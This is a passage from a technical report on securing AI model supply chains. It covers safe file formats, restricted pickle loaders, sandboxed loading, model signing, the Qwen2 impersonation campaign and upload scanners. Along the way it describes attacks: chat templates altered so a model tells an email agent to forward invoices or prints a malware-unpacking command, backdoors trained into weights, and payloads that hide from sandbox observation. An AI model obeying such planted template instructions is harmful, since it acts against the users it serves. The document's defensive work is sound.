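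A cloud company controls the machines that run the models in its catalogue, whereas an open hub usually hands files to users and cannot control how they are run. The cloud company can patch the loader for every customer at once, block outbound traffic, withhold credentials and keep a fixed copy of a model it has tested. Nvidia also signs the models in its NGC catalogue. These protections are strongest for models the company hosts itself, and some apply only if the customer switches them on.

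When the catalogue passes through models from Hugging Face, much of the uncertainty about who published them remains. The green check mark in Model Garden means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI, but customers could easily mistake it for publisher verification. Google also inherits the gaps in Hugging Face's scanners, which Digregorio and colleagues saw label Skops exploits "Safe".

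Popularity is another weak point, because both Microsoft and Google use it to choose which Hugging Face models to add. The fake Privacy Filter repository topped Hugging Face's trending list. A similar campaign could make a model with a payload that runs on loading popular enough to be considered for a catalogue that adds popular models automatically.

The removal of a model may also take longer to affect catalogue customers. Google removes a model from its Hugging Face gallery as soon as a scan flags malware, but this does not necessarily stop endpoints already running it. Microsoft's managed compute documentation gives no deadline for withdrawing a stored copy after Hugging Face removes the original. Before deploying a model from either catalogue, customers should ask who will warn them if it turns out to be malicious, and how soon.

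## Isolating model loading

On an open hub, protection against harmful code has to come from the file format, the loader or a sandbox around the loader. PyTorch's security policy (*SECURITY.md*) recommends safer formats and a sandbox for untrusted models.

### Accepting only data

The strictest option is for a platform to reject any format that can carry instructions. *DITTO* (2026), a study of pickle scanning, classifies safetensors, GGUF and Protocol Buffers as data-based formats because they limit a file's contents to fixed kinds of data. A platform can enforce this rule on its own servers, so it protects every user regardless of the software they use to load the model.

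A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each block of numbers, its shape and its position. The loader only reads the header and copies the numbers, so the file gives an attacker no way to call a function. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found an early weakness in the format that let an attacker append data to a valid file, so that two programs might read the same file as different models. The specification now requires the header to account for every byte. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced in April that the foundation would host the format, so the format's future depends less on who owns Hugging Face.

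A platform should list the formats it accepts, because banning pickle alone is not enough. TensorFlow's SavedModel format uses Protocol Buffers instead of pickle, but a saved model can still include operations that read files or contact a server. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks of this kind, one of which gave the attacker a way to log in to the victim's machine. The attacks started when the model processed its first input, after loading had finished.

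Accepting only data would exclude every model that needs custom code, including all of PyTorch Hub, and every model that exists only as a pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model. Many also offered a safetensors copy, but 21% had only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

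Pickle is still widely used. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports more than 1.3 million pickle uploads to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. The pickle count overstates how many models depend on the format, because Transformers automatically saves training settings in a pickle file called training_args.bin. A platform could reject those files without losing any weights.

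### Converting files before distribution

A platform can accept pickle models but distribute only safetensors versions, which it makes by opening each model once and copying out the tensors. This removes pickle payloads, but it also drops everything else in the file, such as the model's program code. The new file has a different digest, so a signature on the original no longer matches, and users have to trust the platform's conversion.

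Conversion also moves the risk to the platform, because the converter has to load the pickle. In 2024 HiddenLayer found that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over Hugging Face's conversion service. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could then hijack other models sent for conversion and use the conversion bot's name to propose changes to any repository. A converter therefore needs its own sandbox, with no credentials that work on other people's repositories.

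### Restricting what a pickle can call

A restricted loader still opens pickles, but it checks the name of each function or class the file tries to import and stops loading if the name is not on an approved list. This protects against pickle payloads but not against custom code, which Python runs separately.

#### PyTorch's weights_only setting

With weights_only on, PyTorch permits only what it needs to rebuild arrays of numbers and some basic types. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that the setting has been on by default since version 2.6, unless a program specifies its own pickle module.

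Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the setting would block. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The 15.4% figure applies to this pickle-only sample, not to the whole 44.9%.

When PyTorch blocks a file, its error message includes instructions for approving the blocked function. It also notes that loading the file with the weights_only setting turned off "will likely succeed", and warns users to do either only if they trust the source. Some libraries turn the setting off themselves. Flair, a library for labelling words in text, does so to load its own models. Users can override such libraries by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1, in which case Flair models fail to load instead of running unchecked.

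The restriction has also had serious flaws. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* describes a flaw that let an attacker run commands even with weights_only on. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6. Another flaw, published in January 2026, let a crafted file corrupt memory and possibly run code; OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fix. PyTorch warns that memory corruption may still be possible and that the setting does not prevent a file from crashing the program.

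#### Fickling's allowlist

Fickling is a free tool from the security company Trail of Bits. Its developers examined 3,000 pickle files from leading Hugging Face repositories and listed the imports they judged harmless. An approved import must not run code, read or change an object's attributes, import anything else or open another pickle. One line at the start of a program applies the list to every pickle the program loads:

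```py
import fickling
fickling.hook.activate_safe_ml_environment()
```

Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that the list blocked every malicious file in its test and accepted 99% of the clean ones. Digregorio and colleagues later tested Fickling on models collected by Kellas and colleagues. It again stopped every attack, but blocked 96 of 254 harmless models (37.8%). The results for harmless models probably differ because Trail of Bits used files from public repositories much like those used to build its list, while Kellas and colleagues chose models from libraries that often define their own classes.

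Fickling can also check a file before opening it, but this check had a flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026) explains that two parts of the check shared a record of imports already reported. The first part marked every import as reported, so the second skipped them all without consulting the allowlist. A malicious file could pass as "LIKELY_SAFE", and Fickling's own load function would then run it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* lists version 0.1.12 as the fix. Each part worked correctly alone, so finding the problem would have required testing the complete check with a harmless but unapproved import.

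#### PickleBall

PickleBall replaces the single approved list with one for each type of model. It builds the list from the source code of the library that made the model, without opening the model itself:

1. It starts with the class the library is supposed to return, such as Flair's word labeller.
2. If the class names a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall approves that function and adds the types of its arguments to a queue.
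3. If not, it approves the class and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
4. It repeats this for each type in the queue until none are left.

PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. If the file imports something unapproved, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and continues, raising an error only if the program later tries to use the stand-in. This helps with models that contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them.

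Kellas and colleagues tried 84 malicious models, and neither PickleBall nor weights_only let any of them run. They also tried 252 harmless models from 16 libraries:

| Library | Models tested | Loaded with weights_only | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv11 (object detection) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Flair (word labelling) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (telling speakers apart) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
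| YOLOv5 (object detection) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech synthesis) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries, and the tool still blocks most YOLO models. Some of these models refer to the same code by inconsistent names, so a list of exact names doesn't cover them. The two MeloTTS failures occurred because the model opened a second pickle while producing speech. PickleBall adds a median of 1.75% to loading time and takes a median of 14 seconds to build a list. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the sixteen libraries before the tool could analyse them.

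An attacker might still combine approved functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but left the possibility open.

Later tests broadly confirm the results. When Digregorio and colleagues repeated the comparison with slightly corrected data, PickleBall blocked 20.5% of harmless models and missed no attacks. Ohayon and colleagues make the fair criticism that PickleBall needs a list for each library. Kellas and colleagues build the lists from source code and use verified harmless models only for testing, although Ohayon and colleagues write that PickleBall depends on such models.

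Ohayon and colleagues report that their own scanner scores 81.22% on PickleBall's data, against 76.09% for PickleBall. They use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + harmless models blocked + attacks missed)

The F1 score weights a missed attack and a blocked harmless model equally. A tool that caught 74 of the 84 attacks and blocked 20 harmless models would score 83%, higher than PickleBall, despite missing ten attacks. Each attack a loader misses can lead to a stolen password, so the F1 score alone is a poor reason to replace PickleBall.

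### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

The main types of sandbox differ in how they handle system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open a file or a network connection.

| | Container | User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles system calls | The host's own kernel | A separate program that imitates a kernel | A second kernel inside the virtual machine |
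| What an escape requires | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container software | Usually a flaw in the imitation, then another in the host | A flaw in the software or hardware that separates the machines |
| What may break | Little | Programs that use unusual system calls; file access is slower | Programs that need direct access to the host's hardware |
| Graphics processor, as of 2025 | Easy to add | Some Nvidia models and drivers | Not supported by Firecracker; other virtual machines can take over a whole processor |

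A container is the easiest option to set up and stops ordinary malware from reaching the user's files, unless someone has made those files available inside it. It is a weaker barrier against an attacker who knows a kernel flaw. A virtual machine suits a company that loads many models from strangers, or a computer that also holds valuable data.

Graphics processors complicate all three. Large models need one, but access to it exposes the manufacturer's driver, complex software with high privileges on the host. The container escape that Wiz found in Nvidia's toolkit came from this kind of added access. On Macs, Docker containers cannot use Apple's graphics processor directly, so running a model in one can make it too slow to be useful.

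### A sandbox at upload and a sandbox at loading

A platform can run each uploaded model in a sandbox and watch what it does. Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT to do this. It starts the machine learning library first, to keep routine start-up activity out of the recording. It then records system calls while the model loads and compares them with a short list of actions expected for that library. Reading the model file is expected, but connecting to a server while loading a local file is not. Each library's list has between 4 and 21 entries, and an experienced analyst needs one or two working days to add another library.

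RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the study, including four that used a Keras weakness the researchers had found themselves. It also flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The researchers did not manually check the unflagged files, so the number of attacks it missed is unknown.

The large test had other gaps. It skipped files over 16 GiB and monitored only loading, so it would have missed the TensorFlow attacks that run only when the model receives an input. About 12% of the files were left out because they needed extra software. The test also covered only stored model files, not the custom Python code in repositories, which may do unusual things for legitimate reasons.

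An attacker can also write code that does nothing harmful while it is being observed, for example by waiting a week or checking the machine's name. RE-MOAT has no defence against this. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no malicious models that did this, but attackers have had little reason to while platforms rarely run the models they host.

A sandbox at loading protects the user even from code that did nothing harmful at upload. Siddiq and colleagues recommend that platforms sandbox custom code by default. A platform that only serves files would have to build the sandbox into its client software, because the code runs after the files have left its servers. ModelScope's Python library, for instance, could start a container whenever a model needs custom code. Users could switch the container off, and it would not protect someone who downloads the files with Git and opens them in another program.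 Ollama has more control because most people who download from its registry also run the model with its software.

### Loading a model from a hub that offers no isolation

Until clients do this, users have to build the sandbox themselves. The procedure below uses Linux and Docker to load a model with custom code from ModelScope or another hub that offers its repositories through Git. It separates downloading from loading because only downloading needs the network.

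1. Choose an exact version. Copy the full commit hash from the model's history and record it. Large files are covered too, because Git's large-file extension stores their SHA-256 digests in the commit.

2. Download without loading. With that extension installed, run:

```sh
git clone --no-checkout REPOSITORY_ADDRESS model
git -C model checkout COMMIT_HASH
rm -rf model/.git
```

The last line matters if the address contained an access token, since Git saves the address in that folder.

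3. Look at the files. Find the Python files named in config.json and read them. The entry may point to code in a different repository, which the commit hash does not pin. If so, download and pin that code separately. Prefer safetensors weights and delete any pickle copies.

4. Prepare the container. Build an image called model-loader that contains Transformers, the packages the model needs and a short script, load.py. Do this before the model's code can run, and check each package, because the repository's list of requirements could name a malicious one. The script contains:

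```py
from transformers import AutoModel
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "/model", trust_remote_code=True, use_safetensors=True)
```

5. Run it with no network and no credentials:

```sh
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 32g --pids-limit 512 --tmpfs /tmp \
  -e HOME=/tmp -e HF_HOME=/tmp/hf \
  -v "$PWD/model:/model:ro" \
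  model-loader python /load.py
```

The container can access only the model's folder on the user's disk, and `ro` makes that folder read-only. Transformers copies the custom code to `/tmp`, so that directory is writable, but its contents disappear when the container stops. Docker does not pass the user's passwords or cloud keys to the container unless someone adds them.

6. Add one graphics processor only if the model needs it, with `--gpus device=0`. Choose one that no other job is using, and update Nvidia's driver and container toolkit first.

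7. Test the walls. Before loading the model, replace load.py with a script that tries to contact a server, write to `/model` and read a dummy secret from the user's home folder. All three attempts should fail.

If a package the model needs is missing, it is safer to add it to the image and start again than to turn on the network to install it, which would remove the main protection. This procedure turns the trust flag on, so the custom code runs, and the model has to stay in the same container for as long as it is in use. Any files the model produces also need care, since opening a pickle from the container on the host could run its code there.

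### What an upload sandbox would cost ModelScope

If a sandbox took five minutes for each of the 3,193 repositories with custom code that ModelScope had in October 2025, the total would be:

3,193 × 5 / 60 ≈ 266 machine-hours

Eleven machines could finish in about a day. New uploads, at fewer than ninety repositories a month, would add less than eight hours. Updates would add more, because each new version needs another run.

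The five-minute figure is an assumption. Observation takes up little of that time, since RE-MOAT added at most about six seconds on average to a run on a laptop. The rest would go to copying files, installing packages and loading the model.

Very large models take longer. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabyte a second, reading it takes 33 minutes, and copying it to the machine first takes as long again. If a share p of the repositories took an hour each, the total in hours would be:

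3,193 × (5 × (1 − p) + 60 × p) / 60

This gives about 412 hours if 5% are that large and 851 if 20% are. The cost would rise faster than the hours, because a machine with 2 terabytes of memory costs far more to rent than an ordinary one.

The platform could avoid much of this cost by not loading the model's actual weights. A PyTorch checkpoint keeps its pickle instructions in a small file, separate from the weights, and PyTorch can load a checkpoint without allocating memory for the weights. For custom code, the platform could shrink the model's configuration to a few layers and fill them with random weights. Malicious code could detect either shortcut and not run its attack, so the platform should still run popular models in full.

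Staff time may cost more than machines. If missing software stopped 12% of the repositories, as it did for files in the RE-MOAT test, and a technician needed half an hour to fix each one, the fixes would take about 190 hours. The share could be higher on ModelScope, where Siddiq and colleagues found that custom models were mostly for scientific and other specialised uses. Still, the first pass would require only a few weeks of one person's work and a modest computing bill, so cost alone does not explain why uploads are not sandboxed.

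### Attacks that isolation cannot stop

The container doesn't stop hidden instructions in a chat template, because they act through the model's answers. Suppose a company runs a model in the container above and connects it to an email agent outside. An altered template adds an instruction to forward invoices to a stranger. The model outputs a request to send the email, and the agent, which has the company's password, sends it.

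To limit this attack, the company should restrict what the agent can do. It could allow the agent to email only known addresses and require a person to approve payments. It could also replace the template with the original publisher's version before loading the model.

Harmful behaviour trained into the weights also passes through. Kellas and colleagues exclude it from PickleBall's aims, and converting a file to safetensors preserves it. For example, a coding model could write a hidden security flaw into a program that its user then runs on another machine.

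## Verifying publishers and signing models

A sandbox cannot stop every attack, so users still have to trust whoever made the model. Badges and signatures can help them find out who that is. But people can easily assume these marks prove more than they do, because "verified" may refer to an email address, a company or a set of files.

### What a badge or signature can prove

| Claim | How to check it | What can still go wrong |
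|---|---|---|
| This account controls this email address or web domain | The platform emails a code, or asks the account holder to add a code to the domain's settings | An impostor can own a convincing address or domain |
| This organisation owns this account | The platform's staff confirm it through a contact they found themselves | An attacker can hijack the account later |
| These files came from this signer | The user's software checks a signature | The signer may be a stranger |
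| These files are safe | No badge or signature can prove this | An honest signer can make mistakes, and a dishonest one can sign malware |

Ollama's email check supports only the claim about an address. A domain check is more useful because people can recognise a domain, but an impostor can cheaply register one that resembles a famous company's. Even a genuine company address doesn't show that the company authorised the person using it to publish models. Hugging Face's badge and Docker's Verified Publisher go further by confirming who owns the account. Google's green check mark in Model Garden supports none of the four claims, because it confirms only that a model runs. A familiar account name doesn't prove anything either, because a stranger may have registered it after the owner left, as Unit 42 showed.

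Verifying a publisher's identity does not show that its models are safe, as a campaign called Mir2k illustrates. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The publisher behind Mir2k hid a Windows trojan at the end of GGUF files and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. If the publisher had signed both versions, both signatures would have been valid.

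### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a standard format for signing models, known as OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any type of model file. It keeps the signature in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The process has five steps:

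1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model. For file fᵢ, the digest is hᵢ = H(fᵢ).
2. It lists the digests in a manifest, M.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key, k, which gives the signature s = Sign(k, M).
4. The publisher distributes the manifest and signature alongside the model.
5. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, K. It then computes the digest of every downloaded file and compares it with the manifest.

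The software should accept the model only if both checks succeed:

accept = Verify(K, M, s) and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file

One signature over the whole list of files is safer than a signature on each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from one genuine release with the configuration from another, and every file would still pass verification.

Suppose a university group signs a model with four files, and an attacker who runs a mirror adds one line to the chat template. The digests below are invented and shortened:

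| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest of the download |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3f8a… | 3f8a… |
| model.safetensors | c217… | c217… |
| tokenizer.json | 90de… | 90de… |
| chat_template.jinja | 5b64… | e1f9… |

Verification fails on the last row. The attacker could replace 5b64 with e1f9 in the manifest, but then the group's signature would no longer match. If the attacker signed the altered manifest with a different key, the new signature would be valid, and the user's software would reject it only if it checked for the university's key. The attacker could also delete the signature, which works against any software that accepts unsigned models.

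The example also depends on the manifest including the template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that gets past signing because publishers often sign the weights but treat templates and configuration files as code they can change later. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs blocks the attack. An auditor should also add a Python file that is not in the manifest, since a poorly written verifier might check only the listed files.

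### Ordinary keys and Sigstore

With an ordinary key pair, the publisher keeps the private key secret for years and gives users the public key. If a thief copies the private key, the publisher may not notice, and every user has to learn somehow that the pair is no longer trustworthy.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets publishers sign models without keeping long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a public log, so users can check the signature long after the certificate expires.

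A user checks a model with one command, which must include the identity they expect:

```sh
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "releases@example.org" \
  --identity_provider "LOGIN_PROVIDER"
```

In *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), a design for a directory of AI agents, the software first confirms that the certificate comes from a recognised authority and names the expected publisher. It then checks the signature and looks for proof that the log contains it.

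| | Ordinary key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher must protect | A private key, for years | A login account |
| How users recognise the signer | A public key from a source they trust | The identity in the certificate |
| What a thief can do | Sign until users stop trusting the key | Sign while in control of the login |
| How the publisher can spot misuse | No built-in way | By watching the public log |
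| Privacy | The key need not name anyone | The login identity becomes public |

The log is most useful to organisations. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in public, but the company will notice it only if someone there monitors the log.

Sigstore does not check what kind of person or organisation is behind a login. One sample configuration in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* lists a Gmail address as the expected signer. Anyone can open a Gmail account, so a signature from one does not show who the signer works for. Users still need a reliable way to learn which identity a publisher signs with. A hub could show that identity on the publisher's verified page.

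The log also doesn't record where a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads the same signed file to two sites, the signatures on both are identical. This is an advantage for mirrors, because if OpenCSG copies a model with its signature, users can check the copy against the original publisher's identity without trusting OpenCSG.

### Compressed copies

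Signatures from the original publisher do not cover most of the files that people run on their own computers. These are quantized copies, which store each number in fewer bits, and often a third party makes them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai describe such a copy, Q, as the result of a calculation:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

W is the full-precision weights, θ is the compression recipe, and C is the calibration data used to identify the weights that matter most. M is the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata, and E is the environment, including the compiler and processor. The person who compresses the model can sign the copy, but the signature proves only who made it. A dishonest person could add a backdoor before signing.

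A stronger check is to recreate the file and compare digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded the full build environment, and the format has no field for it. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the main compressed files. After adding a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on standard x86 processors.

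Publishers could make this much easier with a single compiler setting, which produced the same output on every platform tested and increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%. But whoever compressed the model had usually converted the original weights first, so a complete check has to repeat that conversion too. Liu and Tsai did so for one repository. Rebuilding also can't expose a malicious original, because compressing harmful weights correctly gives the same harmful file every time.

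### Kaggle's experiment

Google's security team worked with Kaggle on signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which publishers uploaded models to Kaggle's hub with the usual tools. The hub confirmed the uploader's account to Sigstore, obtained a short-lived certificate, signed the model and stored the signature beside it. Access controls determined who could sign for an organisation. The hub verified the signature and displayed the result, and users could repeat the check in a notebook on the site or on their own machine.

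This design requires almost no effort from publishers, but the signature is no more trustworthy than the account. An attacker who hijacks a Kaggle account would get a valid signature with every upload. Access controls stop strangers from signing as Meta's existing organisation, but not from opening an account with a similar name. OpenSSF's suggestion that users no longer need to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account therefore holds only if the hub also confirms who owns each organisation account.

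Signing a model at upload also can't reveal earlier tampering. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature each time someone uses the model. A group that trains on a shared cluster would then notice if another user altered the weights before upload.

It is unclear whether Kaggle's users can use the system today. OpenSSF calls it an experiment and a "prototyped implementation", but also writes that the partners integrated OMS into Kaggle. Maruseac's (2025) June conference talk, *Taming the Wild West of ML*, also promised practical lessons from the integration. Neither source announces a launch for ordinary users. An auditor should record that the prototype is documented but its availability is not, then upload a harmless model and check it for a signature.

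### Nvidia's signed catalogue

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OMS format. Signed models have a "Signed" badge on their details and version history pages, and the command-line tool shows True for them in a column called "Has Signed Version". Judging by its name, the column may show True even if only one version is signed, so users should check the version they want.

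To verify a model, a user installs the open-source model-signing tool, downloads the model, its signature and Nvidia's public certificate, and runs the check. Nvidia advises users to compare the tool's digest with the expected one, in case they have installed a fake copy.

The certificate comes from the same NGC service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would still succeed for a first-time user. An organisation can protect itself by saving the certificate, confirming it with Nvidia through another channel, and using the saved copy from then on.

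The signature shows only that Nvidia published the files. Nvidia's example of a signed model page is for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Nvidia signs models just before it publishes them, so a user who checks the signature is relying on Nvidia to have obtained the right files from Meta.

### Who refuses an unsigned model?

No loader is documented to refuse unsigned models by default. Sigstore acknowledges that its signing tools leave enforcement to the user. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) reports that enforcement "remains manual" for models that a server downloads at startup. Neither source examined desktop programs such as LM Studio. An auditor can test any loader by deleting the signature from a harmless signed model and trying to load it.

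A loader could record which publishers have signed their models and stop with an error if a later version is unsigned. This would stop an attacker who deletes the signature, without affecting publishers who have never signed. Refusing every unsigned model, by contrast, would probably block most of what people download today.

Organisations that run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, can enforce signatures themselves. Sigstore's model validation operator works as follows:

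1. An administrator records where the model and signature are stored and which identity should have signed.
2. The administrator labels each pod (a group of containers that start together) that needs the check.
3. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the operator adds a small container that verifies the model first.
4. If verification fails, the pod does not start.

The operator enforces verification only for labelled pods, so if an administrator forgets the label, the model runs unchecked. Sigstore introduced the operator as an early alpha version, and Red Hat has since included it in its Trusted Artifact Signer product. Kliukovkin notes that the operator checks files already on a disk and does not control the download. Another container in the same pod could also change the files after the check.

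Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the part of KServe, a model-serving platform, that downloads models. It would support both signatures and pinned digests. Using both helps because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, while a pinned digest accepts only the version the operator chose. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. Computing digests during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate check afterwards, so speed is not a good reason to reject the proposal. For the 140 GB model in Kliukovkin's tests, which took 40.7 minutes to download, 0.1% would be about two and a half seconds.

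### The impersonated Qwen2 models

An attack in autumn 2026 shows which of these checks would have helped. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 and ran a crypto farm. Mass impersonation found on Hugging Face"). The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. The attack targeted people with GPU servers who ran models through the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

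The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October but contained no model. Its Python code installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process if the user had set the trust flag. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Pluto Security warned that the download count is not the number of infected servers.

An email check would have changed little, because an attacker can open seven mailboxes in minutes. A badge on Alibaba's official Qwen account would have helped anyone who looked for it. But the name MENXIANGYU does not resemble Qwen, so people who downloaded the model either did not look at the publisher or did not mind that it was unofficial. Hobbyists often publish tiny test models, so a missing badge would not have seemed strange.

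A rule in the loader would have given more protection. If the two programs had run custom code only from organisations whose identity the hub had confirmed, the miner could not have started unless the attacker had obtained a verification badge. The rule would barely have inconvenienced genuine Qwen2 users, because Transformers already contains the code for Qwen2 and an ordinary copy should not need the trust flag.

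Signing alone would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could have signed the fake with a new email account. Verification would have flagged the fake only for users who had set their software to expect Alibaba's signing identity, and only if Alibaba signed its models.

Stronger identity checks could also have slowed the attacker's return. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. If publishing custom code had required a confirmed identity, the attacker would have needed a new identity after each removal, not just a new username. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, so even a modest cost per account might have mattered. Criminals can buy or steal verified accounts, though, so identity checks would not rule out an attack.

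### Publishing under a pseudonym

One objection to identity checks is that many good publishers have reasons to stay anonymous. An artist on Civitai may fear harassment, and a researcher may live under a government that punishes certain work. A volunteer who compresses models in their spare time may not want an employer to know. Collecting passports would also create a database that thieves could steal. A compulsory check would favour companies with legal departments over the hobbyists who make many of the models people use.

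None of this prevents a platform from checking identity when a publisher wants it to, and displaying the result. The display could use grades:

| Displayed grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unverified | The platform has checked nothing beyond the login |
| Same signer | The key that signed this model also signed the publisher's earlier ones |
| Domain confirmed | The publisher controls the web domain shown |
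| Organisation confirmed | The platform has confirmed who owns the account |

The "same signer" grade would let pseudonymous publishers build a reputation that an impostor could not take over by copying the username, which most hubs do not offer. A publisher could sign every release with the same key for years, and OMS accepts bare keys and self-signed certificates, neither of which has to carry a real name. Sigstore suits this less well because its log permanently publishes the login identity, so a pseudonymous publisher needs an email address with no link to their real name. For compressed models, publishing everything needed to rebuild the file would help even more, since users could then check the copy without knowing who made it.

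Accountability is a better argument for requiring publishers to identify themselves than preventing impersonation is. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety features removed. Requiring real names might deter some uploaders. But the platform can remove a model that breaks its rules without knowing who published it, and China's real-name law shows that a government can require platforms to record users' identities without displaying them.

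Grades can also make a voluntary check compulsory for anyone who wants corporate users, if companies accept only confirmed organisations. A platform can reduce this pressure by requiring confirmed identity only for custom code that nobody has reviewed. Artists who upload LoRAs in safetensors format could then stay anonymous, as could most volunteers who compress models. A pseudonymous researcher with a new model design would have to submit the code for review and accept a delay that a well-known laboratory would not face.

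## Scanning uploads and removing malicious models

A hub that lets strangers publish needs ways to find and remove harmful uploads. Most hubs that check for them use automatic scanners, and each kind of scanner examines only part of what a model can contain.

### What scanners examine

A signature scanner such as ClamAV works on any type of file, but it detects only byte patterns from known malware. Compressing a known malicious program changes its bytes enough to hide it from the scanner.

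A pickle scanner compares the functions a pickle file imports with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, an open-source tool that works this way, and displays the imports it finds. Ohayon and colleagues note that two other scanners on the site, ModelScan and JFrog's, give only a verdict. VirusTotal links its verdict to a public report, which helps users find the reason for a warning.

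Developers train a learned detector on files they have already labelled harmless or malicious. It picks up statistical differences between the two groups instead of using a list of functions.

### Why a list of forbidden functions is not enough

Let I be the functions a pickle imports, F a list of forbidden functions and A a list of approved ones. The two kinds of list lead to different rules:

- Forbidden list: accept the file if nothing in I is in F
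- Approved list: accept the file if everything in I is in A

A scanner can use a denylist, which rejects any pickle that imports a listed function, or an allowlist, which rejects any pickle that imports an unlisted one. Suppose the denylist contains the usual functions for starting a program, but a pickle imports an obscure function from an installed library that can also start one. If that function is on neither list, the file passes the denylist check but fails the allowlist check. Every library a user installs adds more functions, so no one can keep the denylist complete.

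A function's name also doesn't show what the file does with it. Python's getattr fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but Transformers also uses it in the training_args.bin files it saves automatically, so a scanner that forbids getattr will flag large numbers of harmless files. Ohayon and colleagues estimated that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face were false alarms.

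### SafePickle's test

SafePickle, the detector that Ohayon and colleagues built, ignores names and looks at the mix of instructions. The pickle language has 68 of them. For each instruction i, SafePickle calculates:

fᵢ = number of times i appears / number of instructions in the file

If 10 of a file's 200 instructions are REDUCE, which calls a function, the share for REDUCE is 5%. A trained model then classifies the file using the shares for all its instruction types.

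The researchers collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face and labelled them by hand, 648 as harmless and 79 as malicious. On these files SafePickle had an F1 score of 90.01%, while ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal scored between 7.23% and 62.75%. This comparison favours SafePickle because it was trained on files from the same collection. Its score fell to 81.22% on the files collected for PickleBall. SafePickle was also the only tool to detect all nine files in Hide-and-Seek, a set of malicious models designed to evade scanners, though nine files is a small test. The paper describes a fourth test set in one place as synthetic files in joblib, a pickle-based format, and in another as 12 malicious samples that current tools often miss.

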